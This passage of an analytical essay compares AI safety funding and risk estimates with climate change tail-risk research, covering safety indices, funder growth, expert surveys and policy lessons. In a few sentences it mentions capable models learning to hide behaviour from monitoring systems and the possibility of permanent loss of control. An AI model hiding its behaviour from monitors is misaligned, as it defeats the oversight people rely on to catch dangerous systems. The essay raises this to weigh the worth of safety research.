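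Staff numbers avoid some of these problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and compares the investment in such jobs to a rounding error. A large airliner carries roughly 300 people. If each cost $1 million a year in pay and overheads, the total would be $300 million, about a sixth of the outside funding expected for 2026. This figure excludes computing power, which can cost more than the researchers who use it. The headcount also depends on job titles, so it may miss an engineer who does safety work every day, such as building tools for monitoring AI agents.

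The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) instead grades what companies do. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but it leaves the grading to seven outside experts. They scored nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers technical safety research, support for outside researchers and plans to keep control of very powerful AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, DeepMind a D and the other six an F. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. These grades are stronger evidence than a count of blog posts, because the reviewers read the companies' safety policies and five of the nine companies answered a detailed survey.

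The grades can't be converted into estimates of safety spending. A company might spend $500 million on safety and get a D because its plan for controlling advanced AI is unconvincing, or spend little and score well for openness. The index also does not grade Amazon or Microsoft, which account for more than half of the $740 billion.

### Whether AI money brings in safety money

Outside safety funding is growing faster than capital spending. Manifund's total more than triples between 2025 and 2026, while the four companies' capital spending rises by 80%. Part of the increase in safety funding comes from five funders for which Manifund shows zero or no figure for 2025: the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis, BlueDot Impact, Lightcone Commons (a new platform that advises several donors together) and GTR, a new German fund. Without those five, the total still grows about 2.5 times. The 2026 figures are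 largely plans and may not be met, but outside funding would have to fall about 45% short of them before it grew more slowly than capital spending.

As with climate budgets, two rising totals can't show that one caused the other, but Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has explained its decision to spend more on safety. It now expects transformative AI sooner, for reasons that include rapid technical progress, AI systems that write software, and "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies". Commercial success therefore helped persuade it. The technical progress behind that success might have persuaded it anyway, so the investment may explain only part of the increase.

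The boom had brought in few new donors by the summer. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* remarked that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time. A few new donors have come forward since. In September the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through GTR, or at most about €17 million a year.

Much more money for AI safety could come from shareholders in AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes from OpenAI, already accounts for 13% of the money expected in 2026. S&P Global reports that by July both OpenAI and Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Going public would make it easier for their staff to turn shares into donations. *We're building grantmaking.ai* predicts that billions of dollars will flow into AI safety, partly from those employees.

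*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much philanthropic money might reach AI safety. It starts from another analyst's estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year. Donors cannot sell all their shares at once, many will give slowly, and most of the money will go to other causes. If 5% of the $37 billion reached AI safety, it would add $1.85 billion a year and double the present total. But this funding would shrink if AI shares fell, and charities that had hired staff in expectation of it would have to cut back.

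### Competition for people

Crowding out is easier to see in hiring than in budgets. Coefficient encourages its grantees to request more money for computing and higher salaries so they can compete for talented staff. Higher pay means funding grows faster than the work it buys. If a charity's budget triples while the cost of each researcher doubles, it can employ only 50% more researchers.

Funders compete for staff too. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the winners of two grant competitions, which it was due to do in the summer. His departure may not have caused the delay, but few people in the field have experience running such a programme. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it has closed one open call for proposals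 because it lacked the people to run it alongside other work.

Small grants attract many applicants. When the grantmaking.ai project offered $1 million in 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33. The low success rate suggests that money and experienced reviewers are scarce in different parts of the field, but it doesn't prove that good work went unfunded, since some of the rejected projects were presumably weak.

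A researcher who leaves a charity for a company's safety team still works on safety, and may gain access to stronger models and far more computing power. Safety research loses out if the company gives that person less important questions or keeps the answers secret. Grant totals and publication counts do not record such moves. Coefficient thinks many people at the leading AI companies could achieve more by starting their own projects, and in September it launched Project Tailwind to fund them with grants that can exceed $200 million.

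### Who chooses the questions

Companies have good reasons to prefer safety research that also improves their products, and their preferences matter because they employ so many of the specialists. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, is a possible example. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as would be expected from its roughly $1 million in grants. A likely explanation is that companies do much of the work themselves, without grants. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index questioned how much the industry relies on interpretability and on reading models' written reasoning, since detecting a dangerous model does not make it safe.

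Some donors try to stay financially independent of AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient sometimes invests in private AI and biosecurity companies, but by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its AI policy grants do not depend on the value of companies those policies would affect. These precautions protect the independence of a few grantmakers, but they can't do the same for a field that expects much of its future money to come from fortunes made in AI.

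AI companies could answer some of these questions about money by reporting, using a shared definition, how many people and how much computing power they devote to preventing severe harm. Outside auditors would need to check a sample of the projects, because US agencies reporting on nanotechnology risks counted work that had little to do with risk, and AI companies have at least as much reason to overcount.

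## Whether the climate comparison carries over to AI risk

The money that companies spend on building AI can be compared to either climate finance or investment in oil and coal. In the first comparison, AI safety spending resembles research on climate tail risks, a small item beside a large and broadly helpful budget. The second comparison is possible because spending on AI development builds the source of the risk. Ordinary safety, security and compliance work then corresponds to climate finance, and only research on the most severe AI risks corresponds to tail-risk research.

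### Data centres as wind farms or as coal mines

Outside funders give AI safety about one dollar for every 400 that four large technology companies invest, and solar geoengineering gets one dollar for every 48,000 of climate finance. Both ratios are small, but the two kinds of mainstream investment affect risk differently. A wind farm makes extreme warming less likely even if its owner cares only about profit, whereas a data centre does nothing comparable to prevent AI disasters. It may even make them more likely if a company uses it to train a powerful model that nobody knows how to control.

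Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* uses the fossil fuel comparison to make the AI industry look strange. It describes an imaginary world where oil companies and environmental activists form one friendly community and go to the same parties, and where Greta Thunberg gets bored of protesting and becomes a coal baron. AI safety worked much like this at the time, since two of the biggest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers.

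Suppose a company spends $80 billion on building AI, $18 billion on ordinary safety, security and compliance, and $2 billion on research into severe risks. If AI investment resembles climate finance, the $2 billion should be compared with the other $98 billion, which gives about 2%. If it resembles fossil fuel investment, the $2 billion should be compared with the $18 billion of ordinary protective work, which gives 11%, and all $20 billion of protective work should be compared with the $80 billion spent on creating the danger, which gives 25%.

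| | AI investment as climate finance | AI investment as fossil fuel investment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI investment on the risk | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Counterpart of climate finance | Data centres and model development | Ordinary safety, security and compliance work |
| Counterpart of tail research | All AI safety spending | Research on severe risks |
| Meaning of one safety dollar in 400 | Specialised research is a small part of a large protective effort | Protection is small beside the activity that causes the danger |
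| If AI investment doubles and safety spending does not | Safety looks more neglected, but the world may be safer | The danger grows and protection does not |
| Likely remedy | Move a little money to safety | Spend more on safety, build more slowly, or both |

Neither comparison fits well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, but the danger from a data centre depends on what it runs. One used to recommend films adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of AI, while one used to train the most capable models may add a great deal. The fossil fuel comparison therefore suits only part of the four companies' $740 billion, and their headline spending plans do not show how large that part is.

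### Building AI carefully to reduce the risk

Some people who worry about AI would reject the coal mine comparison because they think a careful company can reduce the risk by building powerful AI before a careless one does. Astral Codex Ten explains this view by describing how the companies began. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, was an early advocate of AI safety. OpenAI's founders warned how much damage AI could do if people built or used it incorrectly, and safety researchers later left OpenAI to start Anthropic. A developer with a comfortable lead could take its time testing its systems, whereas close rivals would skimp on anything that delayed them. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that respond to shame, and might let less careful companies take the lead.

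The argument for a careful company joining the AI race has no real parallel in the oil industry, because a conscientious driller's oil warms the planet as much as anyone else's. The argument depends on how much the careful company speeds up its rivals. Suppose that if no careful company joins, a careless one will eventually build very powerful AI with a 30% chance of disaster. If a careful company joins, it has a 50% chance of winning the race, and a 15% chance of causing disaster if it wins. The competition leaves the careless company less time for safety, so its own chance of disaster rises to 40%. The overall chance is then 27.5%, slightly lower than the original 30%. If competition instead raises the chance of disaster to 20% for the careful company and 45% for the careless one, the overall chance is 32.5%, and the careful company has made things worse.

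Nobody can measure these numbers. Astral Codex Ten itself says that creating OpenAI probably started a race with DeepMind. It is also doubtful whether the companies are careful, since outside experts who graded them for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 gave none a grade above D+ on existential safety.

The essay also considers a more hopeful comparison, in which building AI and making it safe go together like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. This comparison suits faults that engineers can study after an accident and then fix, but it suits a permanent loss of control much less well, because there might be no chance to correct the fault afterwards.

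Safety work inside AI companies also raises a version of the moral hazard objection to solar geoengineering, because it could make a dangerous activity look respectable. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* urged effective altruists to set aside their close ties to the industry and treat AI companies as the real risk, and another liked the comparison with ExxonMobil. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute likens technology companies' influence on research to the oil industry's long relationship with Hollywood. It adds that some academic and non-profit members of the Partnership on AI, a body meant to develop good practice, concluded that they were there to lend it legitimacy rather than to be heard.

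These criticisms are a good reason to want independent safety research, but they don't show that company teams are useless. As Astral Codex Ten points out, the companies pay those teams well and give them access to the latest models, which outsiders often lack.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

A climate tail risk is unlikely by definition, but many AI researchers do not see an AI catastrophe as a remote possibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, most of whom gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, according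 to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

Answers vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for one version of the 2023 question. In the paper's own survey, people arriving at a Harvard event on AI extinction answered nearly the same question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

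In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of experts about a more precisely defined disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if AI soon matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With just over 8 billion people alive, those chances imply at least 16 million and 80 million expected deaths, respectively.

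In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) distrust such forecasts because asking scientists for a probability assumes they can predict the future and hides their uncertainty. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024 and asked what one thing worried them most. Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, while 10.6% concerned malicious use, 9.9% misuse and 8.8% misinformation. Another 4% concerned keeping AI under control or in line with human values.

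The two surveys are compatible. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Asking for a single worry shows what comes to mind first, but not how much harm people expect from their other worries. Both surveys' results also depend on who replied, and only 7.6% of the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues contacted did.

If the higher estimates are right, AI catastrophe is too likely to be called a "tail risk", and the case for spending on it is stronger than the case for most climate tail research. If the probability is 2% or less, AI catastrophe is much more comparable to climate tail risks.

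### Neglect inside a rich industry

Severe AI risk could be neglected even if funding to reduce it is growing quickly. In *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, Rockwell (June 2023) asked other effective altruists to say in advance what would count as enough AI safety (AIS) work.

Jackson Wagner proposed the global campaign against climate change, or the American defence industry, as a benchmark for the response to AI risk. On that scale, governments would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, tens of thousands of people would work on strategy and law, and many more would contribute simply because it was their job. There would also be backup options, such as geoengineering in the case of climate change. Geoengineering is an awkward example, because solar geoengineering gets only $44 million a year in the field he treats as the model of a well-funded cause.

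The contributor Linch compared AI safety with efforts to prevent the worst biological disasters, which received roughly $1 billion a year, adjusted for how well the money was spent. If AI safety were ten times as important and tractable, the two fields would be equally neglected, relative to their promise, once AI safety received $10 billion a year. Outside funders expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026. If spending on biological risks has not changed, the next dollar for AI safety would do about five times as much good as the next dollar for preventing biological disasters. If AI safety were only twice as promising, the next dollar would do nearly equal good in either field. Linch also warned that spending on other risks would not stay constant.

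Thomas Larsen estimated AI safety spending in 2022 at about $200 million, including $50 million inside the companies. After another contributor argued for counting more of the money spent recruiting people to the field, Linch suggested about $300 million. Outside funding alone is now expected to be at least six times that, so funding is much less scarce than it was during the debate.

Carl Shulman proposed testing whether media attention led to more than a few hundred people working on the problem, and whether governments prioritized safety when it conflicted with winning a race. Money alone would not be enough to pass this test. He pointed out that the US Congress rejected a good pandemic prevention bill even though the Covid-19 pandemic had received enormous attention.

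Wagner's benchmark is probably too high for AI safety. Cutting emissions means replacing power stations, vehicles and factories worldwide, while making AI safer mostly requires research, testing, rules and perhaps delay. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* predicts that the direct cost will be trivial by comparison. The world might therefore handle AI well while spending only a small share of its AI investment on safety. The benefits people give up by waiting could be worth more than this spending, but safety budgets don't include them.

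Another forum contributor said AI safety was more neglected than climate change, but that they had almost no idea how to make progress on it, whereas the path for climate was fairly clear. If progress on AI safety is that hard, the difficulty could cancel the advantage of adding money to a small budget, as it could for climate tail research.

That pessimism may be out of date. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood, who once thought that preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals would need a fundamental insight. He now thinks something closer to a list of 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem. Dahlgren concludes that AI safety, like climate change, mainly lacks political will. If so, paying to persuade companies and governments to adopt known measures may be worth more than paying to find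 new ones. But nobody has tested those measures on systems much more capable than today's.

### Whether everyday safety work covers the worst cases

Much ordinary safety research could help reduce severe risks, just as emissions cuts make extreme warming less likely. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found that safety researchers study problems at every stage of an AI system's life. It argues that people are wrong to associate the field mainly with existential risk.

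*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains how everyday and extreme safety could overlap. It breaks the risk from a given hazard into three parts:

**risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard**

Robustness research reduces vulnerability by helping systems withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring reduces exposure by looking for misuse and hidden behaviour. Alignment research makes the systems less hazardous. If risk is the product of vulnerability, exposure and hazard, halving all three would cut it to an eighth. A fourth area, systemic safety, deals with surrounding conditions such as malicious use and poor decision-making.

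The multiplication works only if each protection still holds in the worst case. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests from amateurs may block far fewer from a skilled attacker, and a monitoring system may miss behaviour that a very capable model has learned to hide. Emissions cuts are more dependable in the worst case, because emitting less carbon dioxide lowers the chance of passing any given temperature.

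*Second Thoughts* says all AI risks come through one channel, the growing capability of the systems, much as climate harms come through greenhouse gases. On that view, slowing capability growth corresponds to cutting emissions. Making a given system more reliable is closer to building a sea wall, which protects people only from floods up to the height its designers chose.

Making an AI system more reliable can also increase its use. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious error in two of every million tasks, and engineers halve the rate. If customers then trust it with four times as many tasks, there will be twice as many serious errors. The work was still worthwhile because each task is safer, but it did not reduce total harm, whereas replacing a coal plant with a wind farm does reduce emissions.

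A study by MIT researchers gives a rough idea of how much ordinary measures might reduce AI risk. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their estimates for every risk fell when they assumed people took cost-effective precautions, but five stayed above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, and all 24 stayed above 5%.

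By these estimates, ordinary precautions help but leave a large danger. But the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, even if nobody died, so its results are weak evidence about extinction. The benefit of the precautions is also the experts' guess rather than a measured effect.

A count of AI safety spending would be more useful if it included only work that targets a way AI could cause severe harm, whether or not that work also improves a product. One participant in an online debate applied the idea of everyday protection much more broadly, suggesting that all of Alphabet's 2022 operating expenses, about $203 billion, could count as AI safety spending because the company does not want to end the world and its programmers spend their lives trying to make code do what they intend. By that standard, an oil company's whole budget would count as climate protection if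 its managers did not want the planet to overheat.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think scientists study extreme warming too much, and similar critics in AI complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions and faked images. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

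Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

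Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms, and in the first experiment it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

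One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the difference was just short of statistically significant. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily be due to chance.

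The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that people should generally assume claims of distraction are false. A reader can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a regulator with ten investigators has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments on moral hazard have the same limitation.

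Evidence on funding is thin. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after many warnings that spring about extinction from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The warnings evidently did not deter this funder, but its grants to one group cannot show what happened across the field.

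Warnings of extinction may also be too ineffective to distract many people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced lasting public action. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Campaigners against severe risks may therefore gain from working with people who care about present harms, provided the measures they agree on also apply to the most dangerous systems.

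### Differences that change the conclusion

Companies can sell some kinds of safety, such as protection against data leaks, while research on climate extremes has almost no paying customers. The AI safety work that customers value therefore needs less charity than climate tail research does. Donors and governments still have to pay for research that protects everyone, such as studies of dangers beyond the next product. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever beat unsafe AI on cost, the way clean energy now often beats coal. If that is right, falling prices will not make AI safer as cheap solar panels helped the climate, and safety will depend more on rules.

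AI also changes much faster than the climate. Estimates of climate sensitivity took decades to narrow, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that experts on its panel raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it left society less time to adapt. Speed is a reason to spend sooner, since a project that needs 20 years to produce results may finish too late. Speed also helps researchers, who can test a model in days while an oceanographer may wait decades for a trend to appear, though a finding about this year's model may not hold for next year's.

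Climate science has an agreed physical theory that can be checked against thermometers and ice cores, and AI risk has no equivalent. When *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people rule it out as impossible, and another that current methods do not lead to general AI. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* argues that climate scientists' warnings deserve more trust than AI researchers', and that effective altruists should give climate change priority. Its main reason is that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble Christian ones. This is a weak reason, because a prediction can sound religious and still be true, and the lack of an agreed theory is a better reason for caution.

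Research that settled even part of the disagreement about AI risk could be extremely valuable, because it might change what companies build and what governments allow. But without a theory of AI risk, funders will find it hard to tell which projects reduce it, so more of their money may be wasted. The contrast with climate is smaller for the very worst outcomes, because physics cannot predict when extreme warming would cause a famine or bring down a government.

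Climate change and AI risk also differ in how many people would have to change their behaviour. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a long-time climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and perhaps a dozen countries that matter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, says that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change and stronger immediate competition. Few companies can train the most powerful models, but many people can use or adapt a model once its developer has released it. Governments therefore have the most control before release, and that control may not last. In June 2026 the US government used a single directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. It could not act nearly as quickly on emissions from the world's cars and boilers.

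The campaigner adds that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. AI's promised benefits make restraint harder to defend and weaken the fossil fuel comparison, since slowing AI could delay treatments as well as dangers. But fossil fuels also brought great benefits, which are a large part of why cutting emissions took so long.

### Lessons that climate writers offer

Some writers draw practical advice from climate change without using the ratios. Second Thoughts recommends building organisations and political relationships before the right policies are known. Solar panels in 1975 cost about 400 times what they did in 2023, so a government that tried to require them then would have failed. When the technology became affordable, groups that had spent years working with politicians were ready to help write the US climate law of 2022. The essay predicts that better technical tools will make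 AI rules possible in the same way. Its example is a reliable hidden mark on AI-generated material, which a government could require only after someone had invented it.

The advice depends on having time, so it looks better the more slowly AI develops. Second Thoughts assumed in 2023 that the most serious dangers were still some way off and that a patient movement could gradually win people over. If AI progresses as quickly as in the rapid scenario that the Forecasting Research Institute gave its experts, a campaign modelled on fifty years of climate politics would be too late.

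*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against repeating the climate movement's neglect of adaptation. For years many campaigners treated preparing for a hotter world as surrender. Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness" in 1992, though he had changed his mind by 2008. The essay says AI safety advocates could make a similar mistake if they concentrate on controlling AI companies and leave hospitals, power grids and courts unprepared. It cites researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that control gets harder as more developers learn to build advanced systems.

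Adaptation to AI risk does not fit easily into a comparison of research budgets, because hospitals and electricity companies would pay for much of it from their normal budgets. A count of AI safety grants would leave it out, just as counts of solar geoengineering funding leave out sea walls.

The same essay argues that a crisis leads to large changes only when a movement is already pressing for them and has workable ideas. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not change climate policy in proportion to the problem. Some forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect smaller AI disasters to prompt protective laws before a very large one happens. The climate record is a reason to doubt this forecast, although a sudden AI disaster with an identifiable company behind it might be harder to ignore than a flood that climate change made somewhat more likely.

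*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a better model. Scientists agreed about the danger, companies had substitutes for the chemicals, and poorer countries received money and technology to help them switch. Scientists do not currently agree about the danger from AI, and it is unclear what could replace very powerful AI. Sharing AI's benefits and the results of safety research is the easiest part to copy, because countries could begin without agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe.
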